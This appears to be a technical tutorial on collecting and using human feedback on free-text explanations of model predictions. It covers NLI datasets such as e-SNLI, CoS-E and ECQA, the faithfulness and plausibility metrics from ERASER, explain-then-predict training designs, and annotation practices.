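# Human feedback on free-text explanations of model predictions

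## Highlights, free-text explanations and what people can judge in each

A free-text explanation of a model's prediction is a sentence or two of ordinary language stating why an input received a given label. Language models can generate these explanations along with their answers, and people can rate them, choose between two, correct a wrong clause or write a better one. Researchers use this feedback to train the model further or evaluate it. The practice grew out of an older one, in which people explained a label by marking words in the input, and most of the early vocabulary and mathematics come from that earlier practice.

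Much of the work uses natural language inference. The model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral otherwise. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) published *e-SNLI*, a large collection of such pairs with crowd workers' reasons for the labels. For example, the premise "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track" and the hypothesis "A white race dog runs around his yard" are labeled contradiction, with the reason "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."

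### Kinds of explanation, kinds of label

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of human explanations and sorts them into three types. A highlight is a subset of the input's words or sentences marked as the reason for the label. For the dog pair, a person might mark "track" and "yard". Many papers call this an extractive rationale, but Wiegreffe and Marasović prefer "highlight" because "rationale" implies a human-like intention. A free-text explanation can use any words, including ones that aren't in the input, such as "usually" and "someone's" for the dog pair. A structured explanation is also written in language but follows a fixed form, such as a chain of facts leading to the answer. One dataset of school science questions has about six linked facts per question.

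The gold label is the answer marked correct in the dataset, and the predicted label is the model's output. The e-SNLI workers saw the gold label and explained that. If a model outputs "neutral" for the dog pair, the sentence about race tracks is still a decent reason for the right answer, but it doesn't explain why the model got it wrong.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how well a person thinks an explanation supports the label. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what drove the model's prediction. A rater can judge plausibility from the input, the label and the explanation, but these aren't enough to judge faithfulness, which depends on how the model made its prediction. For example, a classifier might have learned from its training data that premises with numbers in them mostly go with contradictions, and so base its prediction on the word "eight".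 A rater would find both the highlight "track, yard" and the sentence about race tracks plausible, even though neither describes what drove the prediction.

When people rate plausibility, they judge different things in highlights and free-text explanations. A rater can find a highlight too long, too short or irrelevant, but not false, because it makes no assertion. A free-text explanation can be false ("dogs with numbers on them never have yards"), true but irrelevant, or true and relevant but incomplete. Raters can also object to its exact wording. A strict reader might object to "usually" in the race-track sentence, since a track that is not usually in a yard could be in one this time, which sounds more like neutral than contradiction. That objection doesn't apply to the highlighted words "track" and "yard", because the reader has to supply the connection between them.

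The meaning of a highlight or a free-text explanation depends on the label it supports. Camburu and colleagues point out that "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". For *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko had several people highlight film reviews. One annotator marked a passage beginning "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as grounds for calling a review positive, while another marked part of the same passage as grounds for calling it negative.

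### Training on highlights

That 2007 paper is an early source for the idea of using marked words as a training signal. The authors' reasoning was that a label alone leaves the learning algorithm to work out which of thousands of words earned it, while a person who has just read the review already knows. From each marked-up review they made copies with one highlighted passage deleted. They then required their classifier, a linear model that gives each document a score, to satisfy

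score(original) − score(copy with a highlight deleted) ≥ μ

for a positive review, and the reverse for a negative one, with some slack for exceptions. The margin μ sets how much less sure the classifier should be once the evidence has gone. At the largest training size, accuracy on 200 held-out reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. The marking was fairly cheap. Three of the four annotators timed in the study took roughly twice as long to give a label with highlights as to give a label alone, although the fourth took more than four times as long.

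For neural networks a more common recipe adds a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_task + λ Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ) aᵢ²

Here L_task is the ordinary loss for getting the label wrong. The mask value mᵢ is 1 if a person marked word i and 0 otherwise. The attribution aᵢ measures how strongly word i affects the model's output, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For the dog pair, suppose the attributions are 0.5 for "track", 0.4 for "yard", 0.6 for "eight", 0.1 for "white" and zero elsewhere. These figures are invented, as are all those for the dog pair below. The marked words, "track" and "yard", add nothing to the sum because 1 − m is zero for them. The penalty is λ(0.6² + 0.1²) = 0.37λ, nearly all of it from "eight". Training therefore pushes the model to depend less on the number, while the penalty doesn't limit how much it uses "track" and "yard".

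Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a penalty of this form, using the gradient of the model's log probabilities with respect to each input as the attribution. The penalty shrinks irrelevant gradients rather than enlarging relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. In their clearest test, they altered images of handwritten digits by adding a grey patch in one corner, whose shade revealed the digit during training but was random at test time. Without the penalty, the network scored 55% on the test images, against 96% for the same network on ordinary digits. When a mask marked the patches as irrelevant, accuracy returned to the ordinary level. Ross et al. advise raising the penalty's weight, λ, until the two parts of the loss are of similar size, and found that a much larger value reduced accuracy to chance.

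This works because the attribution is computed from the model itself, so changing it means changing how the model arrives at its label. Feedback on words can also be used without the penalty, by editing the training data directly. The survey *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) describes a 2016 experiment in which crowd workers looked at word relevance scores for ten predictions of a topic classifier and picked out words that should not have counted. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier, which generalised better after each of three rounds. Of the 15 studies in the survey, seven collect feedback as words or word scores, and only one collects it as reasoning.

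### Scoring highlights

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven datasets with human highlights into one benchmark and proposes standard scores for them. Some scores measure plausibility by comparing the model's highlight with a person's. Others test whether the highlight reflects what the model relied on.

Token F1 belongs to the first group. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's marked words that the person also marked) and recall (the share of the person's marked words that the model also marked). If the model marks "number", "eight" and "track" and the person marks "track" and "yard", they share one word, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. A looser variant counts two spans as a match if they overlap enough. "On the track" and "the track" match because they share two words out of three, which is above the benchmark's threshold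 of one half.

People agree fairly well on which words to highlight, which sets a usable upper limit for these scores. On e-SNLI, individual annotators' highlights reach an average F1 of about 0.80 against the majority's. A model that learned to select words with only the labels as supervision scored 0.38. The same architecture trained on human highlights scored 0.69 and predicted the labels about as well.

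The second group consists of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Write x for the input, r for the highlight and y for the label the model predicted:

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r)

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

Sufficiency asks how much confidence the model loses when it sees only the highlight, so a low value is good. Comprehensiveness asks how much it loses when the highlight is gone, so a high value is good. Take two models that both give "contradiction" a probability of 0.90 on the dog pair, each with the highlight "track, yard":

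| | Whole input | Highlight only | Highlight removed | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses "track" and "yard" | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Model that uses "eight" | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Token F1 is 1.0 in both rows, since the highlight is exactly what the person marked. Only the deletions reveal the problem with the second model. The two kinds of measure also disagree on real systems. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared two ways of ranking words by importance. Attention uses the weights a network assigns to words internally, while LIME perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the results. Attention agreed better with the human highlights (0.417 against 0.280, on a score for ranked words), but LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129).

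I would not lean too heavily on these numbers, though.

Cutting words out produces text unlike anything in the training data, and a model can behave differently on it for that reason alone. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploits this by adding a routine that detects whether the input is whole or cut and adjusts the output accordingly. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen highlights rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the task score stayed at 58.2. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that human highlights are not necessarily sufficient or comprehensive for a trained model, so a system that copies them closely may get low deletion scores. Even so, deletion scores, unlike raters' opinions, come from the model's behaviour.

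### Where the procedure stops working for sentences

DeYoung and colleagues had free-text explanations for two of their seven datasets, including e-SNLI, but left the explanations out. Applying the steps above to the race-track sentence shows why.

The training penalty needs a mask, which the sentence does not supply because the relation it describes between tracks and yards has no position in the input. The usual substitute is to train the model to reproduce the human sentence word by word. That loss compares the model's words with the human's and affects the label only indirectly, through any parameters the explanation and label outputs share. A model could learn to write that race tracks are not usually in yards while "eight" still determines its label. Objections to a sentence are also harder to act on. If a worker rejects the word "eight" in a highlight, the developer can delete it or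 set its mask value to zero, but if a worker rejects a sentence, the developer has to find out which part was wrong and what in the model should change.

Measuring overlap with a human answer works little better, because a good reason can be worded in many ways. "A dog cannot be on a track and in a yard at once" shares few words with the original explanation and is arguably the better reason. Camburu and colleagues compared their workers' explanations with one another using BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale up to 100, and got a score of 22.51. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), papers that use e-SNLI for evaluation therefore sample 50 to 100 explanations and compare them by hand.

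Sufficiency does have a rough analogue for free-text explanations, which is to test whether a classifier can recover the label from the explanation alone. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it was right 96.83% of the time. But the phrasing of e-SNLI explanations tends to reveal the label ("X implies Y", "X is not Y"), so a high score may reflect the phrasing more than the reason. The score also describes the new classifier, which never saw the premise or the hypothesis, rather than the model whose prediction needed explaining.

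Comprehensiveness is the hardest to apply to free-text explanations. The fact that race tracks are not in people's yards appears nowhere in the input, so there is nothing to delete. Deleting "track" and "yard" would test a highlight derived from the explanation rather than the explanation itself. However, *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) proposes versions of both deletion scores for free-text explanations in tasks that combine images and text. Any such version still has to match the explanation to parts of the input before removing them, so a bad score may come from a poor match. Counterfactual tests avoid deleting the explanation's content. They change the input and check whether the explanation mentions the change that altered the prediction.

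### Labels that no highlight can explain

Highlights are not the better form in general, because some labels depend on information missing from the text, which nobody can highlight. If the hypothesis were changed to "A white race dog is winning", the label would become neutral, because the premise does not establish who is ahead. A person can easily explain in a sentence that a dog can run on a track without being in front. Highlighting "winning" marks the relevant word but does not show that the premise fails to support it, and a model given only that word has no basis for choosing "neutral".

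The e-SNLI instructions reflect the difficulty of justifying some labels with highlights. Workers had to mark at least one word in each sentence for contradictions, but could mark words only in the hypothesis for neutral pairs. Wiegreffe and Marasović regard those neutral highlights as only a step towards the written explanation, which justifies the label. They make the same point about a dataset of online comments labelled for personal attacks, where the label "no attack" is justified by the absence of an insult, which cannot be highlighted. Human highlights also had the most worrying sufficiency scores on neutral pairs and harmless comments, so they did poorly partly because annotators were asked to highlight words when no words could justify the label.

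Repetition causes a smaller problem. If a review contains "great" twice and a person marks it once, the highlight is a valid reason, yet deleting it barely affects the model's prediction because the other "great" remains. Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that comprehensiveness is convenient for measuring faithfulness but that a good highlight doesn't always need it. A sentence such as "the reviewer calls the film great" covers both occurrences, but the deletion test can't be applied to it.

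| Step | Highlight | Free-text explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What a person supplies | Marks on words of the input | A sentence in any wording, with outside facts if needed |
| Training signal | Penalty on attribution outside the marks | Loss on reproducing the human sentence |
| Agreement with people | Token F1 | Human judgement; word overlap is a weak guide |
| Sufficiency | Run the model on the marked words alone | Rough analogue, easily inflated by phrasing |
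| Comprehensiveness | Delete the marked words and rerun | Nothing to delete without first linking the sentence to the input |
| What a reader can judge | Whether the marked words bear on the label | Also whether the stated reason is true, relevant and complete |
| Labels resting on an absence | Cannot be marked | Can be stated |

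## How a model is trained to produce an explanation with its prediction

Training a model to reproduce human explanations can affect its labels, depending on whether it generates the label or the explanation first. Developers have to choose the order early because it determines what later feedback on an explanation can change.

### Two orders and a separate explainer

Write x for the input, y for the label and e for the explanation. A language model generates one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and each token depends on those before it. The chain rule of probability gives two ways to split the probability of an explanation and a label:

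explain-then-predict: p(e, y | x) = p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)

predict-then-explain: p(e, y | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)

For the dog pair, a model of the first kind outputs "A race track is not usually in someone's yard" and then "contradiction", while a model of the second kind outputs them in the reverse order. A single model that generates both the explanation and the label, in either order, is called a self-rationalising model.

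Developers can also leave the predictor unchanged and train a second model, q(e | x, y), to generate a reason for a label given the input and that label. The label can be wrong. For example, given "neutral" for the dog pair, a fluent explainer might produce "The track could be in the dog's own yard."

The two splits are mathematically equal, but a trained model learns each factor imperfectly. An explain-then-predict system generates a single explanation, ê, before it predicts the label. The exact label probability is a sum over every possible explanation, Σₑ p(e | x) · p(y | x, e), which is infeasible to compute, so the system uses p(y | x, ê) instead. A bad explanation can therefore make it mislabel an input it would otherwise have labeled correctly.

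### The losses

All three designs use the ordinary language-model loss, which is the negative log probability of each correct token given the tokens before it:

explain-then-predict: L = −Σₜ log p(eₜ | x, e₁…eₜ₋₁) − log p(y | x, e)

predict-then-explain: L = −log p(y | x) − Σₜ log p(eₜ | x, y, e₁…eₜ₋₁)

separate explainer: L = −Σₜ log q(eₜ | x, y, e₁…eₜ₋₁)

The explanation is much longer than the label, so it makes up most of the first two sums. Suppose a predict-then-explain model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.8 and each of the nine words of the race-track sentence a probability of 0.5. The label adds 0.22 to the loss and the sentence adds 6.24, so the label is about 3% of the total. To correct for this, Camburu and colleagues weighted the two losses as α·L_label + (1 − α)·L_explanation. They tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and got the best validation accuracy at 0.6. In this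 example, that weight raises the label's share only to about 5%.

During training, the model conditions on the words of the human explanation rather than on words it generated. This creates a mismatch in explain-then-predict, where the model learns to predict labels from human explanations but must later predict them from its own. Many of the human explanations give away the label by their wording (label leakage).

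### What a change to the explanation can alter

In explain-then-predict, the model uses the explanation as an input when it predicts the label. If someone replaces the race-track sentence with "Many dogs have a running track in the yard" and reruns the label step, the probability of "contradiction" can fall. It may also not change, since the label step still receives the premise and hypothesis and may have learned to ignore the explanation. A stricter version, the pipeline, predicts the label from the explanation alone, p(y | e), so the premise and hypothesis can influence the label only through the explanation.

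A predict-then-explain model fixes the label before it generates the explanation, so editing the explanation cannot change that prediction. If the developer trains on the edit, later predictions can change, but only through the weights that both outputs share. The explanation loss has zero gradient with respect to the label-only weights, so the size of the change depends on how much the shared weights affect the label.

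A separate explainer shares no weights with the predictor, so feedback on its explanations does not change the predictions. A developer can therefore add readable explanations to a tested classifier without altering it, but cannot fix the classifier by correcting those explanations.

### The early systems

Camburu and colleagues extended an existing network for natural language inference in both orders, predicting first and explaining first. In the predict-first version, a shared encoder turned the premise and hypothesis into vectors. A small classifier computed the label from these vectors, and a separate decoder generated the explanation from them after receiving the label as its first word. Test accuracy was 83.96%, against 84.01% for the network without explanations, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. The model labelled 80 of the first 100 test pairs correctly, but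 the researchers judged only 34.68% of its explanations for those 80 to be correct.

The explain-then-predict design was a pipeline. Accuracy dropped to 81.71%, while the share of correct explanations rose to 64.27%. The order of generation cannot explain all of that rise, because the researchers had selected the earlier model for its label accuracy and the explain-then-predict model for how well it predicted the words of human explanations. The 64.27% also came from a version with an added attention mechanism, and the version without it scored 49.8%.

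In a side experiment in the same paper, networks that received only the hypothesis got 66 of 100 labels right but only about 7 of 100 explanations. They could often predict the label without the premise because certain words in SNLI hypotheses tend to go with certain labels. Predict-then-explain models are therefore at realistic risk of relying on shortcuts like the word "eight" in the dog pair.

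Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, used explain-then-predict but let the predictor see the original input as well as the explanation. They worked with CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions such as what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. They collected human reasons for the answers in the CoS-E dataset and fine-tuned GPT, an early OpenAI language model, to continue each question and its choices after the words "commonsense says". A second model, the text classifier BERT, then received the question, the generated sentence and an answer choice as input. Validation accuracy rose from 63.8% without explanations to 72.6% with them.

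The gain disappeared on a harder version of the dataset, with five choices instead of three. The system scored 55.7% on the test set, slightly below plain BERT's 56.7%. In many of the errors, the generated explanation contained the right answer but the classifier chose another, so an explanation that comes first can influence the label without determining it. For example, the system generated an explanation that a dresser drawer was the only place to store linens, but did not choose "dresser drawers".

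Explanations can also lower a model's accuracy. When Rajani and colleagues rewrote the explanations for 50 random examples to be misleading, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, against a baseline of 50%. Their description doesn't make clear whether they used the misleading explanations in training, testing or both, so the result is only rough evidence of how much the label depends on the explanation.

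Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) simplified the setup in *WT5?!* by fine-tuning T5, a Google model that handles every task as text in and text out, so that one set of weights generated both the label and the explanation. If the input began with "explain", the target was the label, then "explanation:", then the reason. Otherwise, the target was the label alone. They did not need to change the loss, and they could use examples with and without explanations in the same training run.

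The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, reached 92.3% accuracy on e-SNLI, against a previous best of 91.6%. Narang and colleagues showed 100 of its explanations to five raters each, and a majority accepted 90% of them, compared with 78% of the dataset's own explanations. On CoS-E, raters accepted only 30% of the model's explanations and 16% of the dataset's, in large part because that dataset is noisy. The researchers suspected the model had picked up quirks of the human explanations, and warned that it might be making up explanations that sound reasonable.

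### One model or two

*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) compared the designs using the same 220-million-parameter version of T5 throughout. The first three columns below show the designs' label accuracies. The last column, calculated by subtraction from the paper's figures, shows the accuracy when the label step receives the input as well as the generated explanation.

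| Dataset | Label only | Label, then explanation | Explanation, then label without the input | Explanation, then label with the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.95 | 90.81 | 89.11 | 89.32 |
| CoS-E, three choices | 69.16 | 64.84 | 53.47 | 57.05 |
| CoS-E, five choices | 61.75 | 55.61 | 45.45 | 48.98 |

Training a model to produce an explanation with its prediction barely lowers accuracy on e-SNLI but lowers it by several points on CoS-E. A pipeline that generates the explanation first reduces accuracy more on all three datasets, even though it uses twice as many parameters.

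One problem with predicting an answer from the explanation alone is that the explanation can leave out information in the question. For example, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" is a fair reason for the answer "have fun", but it doesn't state the question. With human-written explanations, giving the model the input as well raised accuracy from 68.63% to 80.84% on the five-choice questions, but only from 97.67% to 98.72% on e-SNLI, whose annotators were instructed to write self-contained reasons.

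Bad explanations account for the rest, since accuracy in the last column is still well below label-only accuracy even with the input included. The model that generates the explanation first was never trained on labels, but it must implicitly choose an answer to explain. When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave the same label predictor explanations from the joint model, it recovered the gold label 62.00% of the time on the three-choice questions, compared with 53.47% when the explanations were generated before any label.

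This seems to contradict the large gain that Rajani and colleagues reported on the same three-choice questions. One likely reason is that they trained their classifier on generated explanations, whereas Wiegreffe and colleagues trained theirs on human explanations and tested it on generated ones. This is a guess, because the underlying models also differ, but it still makes sense to train the label step of an explain-then-predict system on generated explanations, since those are what it will receive in use.

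Kumar and Talukdar's *NILE* (2020) combines the designs. As Wiegreffe and colleagues describe it, the system has a separate explainer for each of the three inference labels, and all three generate a reason before a final model chooses a label. Each reason is therefore written for a specific label and can still affect the prediction. This is practical with three fixed labels but much less so when every question has its own answer choices.

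### Learning from a handful of explanations

Human explanations are expensive to collect, and early systems trained on hundreds of thousands of them. Narang and colleagues removed most of the explanations from their training data but kept all the labels. With only 100 explanations, their largest model still beat the previous best word-overlap score on e-SNLI, and its explanations on CoS-E looked as good as before. But on film reviews, where the explanations were highlighted parts of the text, the score for matching human highlights fell close to zero with 100 annotated examples, perhaps because the model had to learn to copy out many separate spans.

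In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) also reduced the number of labels. Their benchmark has four tasks with 48 training examples each, and the model outputs an answer, the word "because" and an explanation. They repeated each experiment on 60 different samples of the data because results from so few examples vary a lot. The input format also had a large effect. For one of their models, marking the two sentences as "premise:" and "hypothesis:" raised accuracy on e-SNLI from 40.7% to 75.0%.

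Larger T5 models predicted labels more accurately and gave more plausible explanations. On e-SNLI, accuracy rose from 79.2% for the smallest model to 87.4% for the largest, and raters' plausibility scores rose from 16.7 to 41.6 out of 100. GPT-3, a much larger model that was given examples in its prompt with no change to its weights, got only 65.4% of the labels right, but its explanations scored 42.4, about the same as the largest T5 model's. Across the four tasks, GPT-3's explanations averaged 50.6 and human ones averaged 76.3.

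These averages probably overstate the quality of the models' explanations. Raters saw explanations only for correct predictions, which *ZARA* (2023) cautions may make the explanations look better than they are. In one task, the model also had only to learn the sentence "This post does not imply anything offensive" to explain posts that weren't offensive. Scores for those posts were above 90, while the best score for offensive posts was 52.6.

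### Does learning to explain improve the labels?

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, reviewed studies that used free-text explanations as extra training targets, including those by Camburu, Narang, Wiegreffe and their colleagues, and found no improvement in task accuracy in any of them. One might expect an improvement, since people often learn a task better when they have to give reasons. Hase and Bansal called it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model could learn to write coherent explanations without this affecting how it does the task.

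They proposed using explanations as inputs instead. A new example has no human explanation, so their system retrieves explanations that people wrote for earlier examples and uses them to predict the label. To test the idea, they created a task in which each input is a list of 20 integers. The label depends on whether one particular integer occurs more often than another, and the explanation identifies which integers to compare. The model scored above 95% with retrieval, while models without explanations stayed below 65%. Retrieval brought no improvement on e-SNLI and two other real datasets.

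The artificial task was built so that the explanation held information the model couldn't easily get elsewhere. Hase and Bansal suggest that on some real tasks a large pretrained model has already learned the information in the explanation, or can infer it from the input. An explanation that race tracks are not usually in yards probably adds little for such a model.

Later work gives better news for training targets. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, took their explanations from a large model instead of from people. They prompted PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to produce a reason and a label for each example, then trained small T5 models on

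L = L_label + λ·L_rationale

where L_rationale is the token-level loss on PaLM's reason. A prefix on the input determines which of the two the small model outputs, so it predicts a label without writing any explanation at all. Any benefit to the label has to come through the shared weights.

On e-SNLI, a T5 model trained this way on 12.5% of the data outperformed one trained on all the data with labels alone. The reduction in training data was smaller on the other datasets, ranging from 75% on a harder inference dataset to 20% on arithmetic word problems.

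Hsieh and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with that of Wiegreffe and colleagues, who used a T5 of the same size on the same e-SNLI task and saw accuracy fall by 0.14 points. Hsieh and colleagues used machine-written reasons and trained the prediction and the explanation as separate tasks, whereas Wiegreffe and colleagues used crowd workers' sentences and trained both outputs as one continuous text. Either difference could matter. The comparison at least rules out the view that shared weights connect the two outputs too weakly for explanation training to help.

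The order of the text also matters in distillation. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) compared small models trained on examples with the reasoning before the label and after it. Reasoning after the label worked better, and those models didn't need to generate it at run time. But in earlier work on prompting, reasoning written after the answer did about as well as no reasoning. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so text can help only if it comes before the answer, whereas training on text after the answer changes the weights and can improve later predictions.

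Label first seems better for a developer who wants a more accurate small model. Explanation first still makes sense if a person will check or correct the reasoning before the model answers, though judging by the accuracy figures above, the model may be less accurate.

### Reasoning traces and explanations to users

Rajani and colleagues called a generated sentence "reasoning" if the model wrote it before the answer, and "rationalization" if the answer was already in the prompt. People who saw only the sentence, without the question, picked out the answer 42% of the time for both kinds.

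Current reasoning models, which generate a long working-out before they respond, usually produce both. Write z for that working-out, the reasoning trace, and e for the explanation in the response to the user. If the response gives the answer first, the split is

p(z, y, e | x) = p(z | x) · p(y | x, z) · p(e | x, z, y)

The model writes its reasoning trace before the answer and its explanation afterward, so the trace can affect the answer but the explanation can't. If a user points out a mistake in the explanation, correcting it doesn't change the answer unless the model runs again with the user's objection in its input. Changing the trace and regenerating what follows can change both the answer and the explanation.

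Developers also train the reasoning trace largely by rewarding correct final answers, while they train the response partly on what people prefer to read. Some products display the trace, and others show a summary of it or hide it. The summary is also generated, and a rater could approve it even if it left out an important step. Anyone collecting feedback should therefore record which text the rater saw.

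A trace that comes before the answer isn't necessarily an accurate account of how the model reached it, and later sections cover the evidence. Some of the trace's benefit may not depend on its content. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* cites work in which models did better with meaningless tokens added to their input, apparently because the extra tokens gave them more computation before answering.

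## Collecting explanations written by people

Most of the models described so far learned from explanations that people wrote for the purpose, and much of that text came from three datasets. Camburu and colleagues paid crowd workers to explain the sentence pairs in e-SNLI. Rajani and colleagues also used crowd workers for CoS-E, which covers the multiple-choice questions of CommonsenseQA, but gave them fewer rules. In *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021) had a private annotation firm write new explanations for the same questions, creating a dataset called ECQA.

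| | e-SNLI | CoS-E | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the writer explains | The gold label | The right answer | The right answer, and what is wrong with each other option |
| Explanations per item | One for training, three for validation and test | One | One |
| Minimum content | Three tokens, not a copy of the input | Four words, not a copy of the input | At least one fact per answer option |
| Checks afterwards | Template filter, 1,000 explanations graded by hand | Template filter, other unspecified checks | Separate quality team, spot checks by the researchers |

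### Before the writing starts

Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend starting with a pilot to see how people explain the task before fixing a format. If the explanations naturally follow a pattern, the developer can build it into the instructions. For example, some CoS-E workers justified the right answer by eliminating the wrong ones without being told to, which a pilot might have revealed. ECQA later required workers to explain why the wrong answers were wrong.

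A pilot can also show that people are bad at explaining the task. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite detecting deception and predicting whether an offender will reoffend as tasks that people may struggle with even after intensive training. Thousands of explanations collected for such a task would mostly be guesses.

The next step is to teach the writers the task and test them on it. A worker who thinks "neutral" means "unlikely" will write fluent reasons for the wrong judgment. For VCR, a dataset of questions about images, workers had to pass an exam in which they answered multiple-choice questions and then wrote a question about one image, with an answer and a reason for it. The researchers read what they wrote.

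Writers also need to agree with the label. In all three datasets, they received the correct answer and had to justify it. Someone who thinks the dog pair is neutral, because the track could be in the yard, has to invent a reason for "contradiction". Wiegreffe and Marasović prefer to have the same person choose the label and explain it. Where that isn't possible, they suggest asking writers whether they agree with the label.

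ECQA's annotators marked only 32 of 10,962 questions as ambiguous, which seems low. In an earlier test on an easier version with three options, people chose the gold answer 95.3% of the time. Some of the misses were surely mistakes, but people who have already seen the official answer may also be slow to object to it.

### Instructions and what they produce

Workers on e-SNLI and CoS-E first highlighted the words that mattered and then wrote an explanation based on them. For e-SNLI, they had to reuse at least half of the highlighted words, spelled the same way, and include some words they hadn't highlighted. Camburu and colleagues reasoned that a correct explanation has to connect the key words. For the dog pair, "is not usually in" connects "track" and "yard".

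Explanations for e-SNLI also had to make sense without the input, so the researchers preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women". For contradiction and neutral pairs, one good reason was enough. For entailment pairs, workers had to explain everything in the hypothesis that wasn't in the premise.

The entailment rule was hard to follow. Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 explanations, giving partial credit of k/n when a worker stated k of the n required reasons. The error rate was 19.55% for entailment, 9.38% for contradiction and 7.26% for neutral. Workers had an incentive to be brief, so they often gave only one reason. The paper reports an overall error rate of 9.62%, which is hard to reconcile with these figures because a sample balanced across the labels would average about 12%.

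ECQA had annotators list short facts supporting the right answer and others against the wrong answers, then combine them into a paragraph. For a question about where a frisbee in play is likely to be, with the answer "air", the CoS-E explanation is "A frisbee floats on air." The ECQA paragraph describes a frisbee as a disc designed for skimming through the air, and adds that a frisbee can be outside or in a park at any time but is on a roof or in a tree only after play. ECQA paragraphs average 49.5 words, compared with 6.8 for CoS-E explanations. Three judges compared the two datasets on 100 questions and preferred ECQA overall in 92% of their verdicts.

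However, requiring annotators to refute every wrong option can produce weak refutations. One annotator wrote "Skydive is an irrelevant answer" for a question about what people do early in the day, which could be said of any wrong answer. In a separate check, judges gave full marks to the supporting facts in 83% of samples, but to the refuting facts in only 67%.

### Templates

Some e-SNLI workers saved time by filling in a template, such as "Just because [entire premise] doesn't mean [entire hypothesis]" for neutral pairs or "[entire premise] implies [entire hypothesis]" for entailment. These sentences fit any pair with that label, so they don't explain why a particular pair has it. Camburu and colleagues listed 56 such templates and flagged every explanation with an edit distance under 10, meaning that fewer than ten small edits would turn it into one of the templates. They flagged 11% of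 the dataset and had those explanations written again.

The filter didn't catch everything. For *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar still removed every training example whose explanation contained the whole premise or hypothesis, which left about 532,000 examples.

Even the good explanations in e-SNLI tend to follow patterns. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) lists 28 templates that fit most of the dataset, such as "X is a type of Y", "not all X are Y" and "X is not the same as Y". Thirteen are for entailment, six for neutral and nine for contradiction. The researchers hadn't asked for any of these forms and called them a natural consequence of the task.

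In the discarded templates, X and Y are whole sentences copied from the input, while in the remaining ones they are the words that matter, which the writer had to find. "A track is not the same as a yard" is a dull explanation of the dog pair, but it identifies the conflict. Wiegreffe and Marasović therefore argue that template-like explanations aren't always uninformative, and that developers should accept the structure where it comes naturally and say so in the documentation.

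The templates still contribute to the label leakage described earlier, and models learn them too. When Camburu and colleagues ran a model trained on e-SNLI on the test set, all but 2.6% of its explanations either contained a negation or matched a template.

### How much one person writes

In the five-choice version of CoS-E, the explanation "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" appears on 529 different questions. Wiegreffe and Marasović think one annotator probably pasted it in. It has four words, the minimum the browser check accepted. "Health complications" appears 134 times, despite being too short to pass that check. Variants of "this word is the most relevant" appear 522 times. Together, these explanations make up about 11% of the dataset. Each question had only one writer, so there was no second explanation to compare them with.

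Errors like these can spread to models that never train on the full dataset. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) used CoS-E explanations as examples in GPT-3's prompt, and GPT-3 reproduced the phrase about rivers.

Explanations also reflect who wrote them, even when the writers are careful. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite work by Geva and colleagues showing that models can overfit to individual annotators when there is only one for every 100 to 1,000 examples. They count e-SNLI among the datasets at risk because its paper reports an average of 860 explanations per worker. But the paper also reports 6,325 workers, which would imply about 5.4 million explanations, and the dataset has only about 610,000. If the number of workers is right, the average is about 96.

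CommonsenseQA groups its questions by concept, and the firm annotating them for ECQA deliberately gave all the questions on each concept to one annotator. This sped up the work and prevented annotators from contradicting each other about the same concept. However, a model may learn one annotator's habits as if they were part of the concept.

Annotators' habits in writing explanations may be quite regular. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) treats each annotator's way of explaining as a stable pattern that a model can learn, using features such as sentence length, vocabulary, negation and the use of "because". A developer who doesn't want the model to learn these habits can limit how much each person writes and test on explanations from people who didn't contribute to the training data.

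### Several explanations for one item

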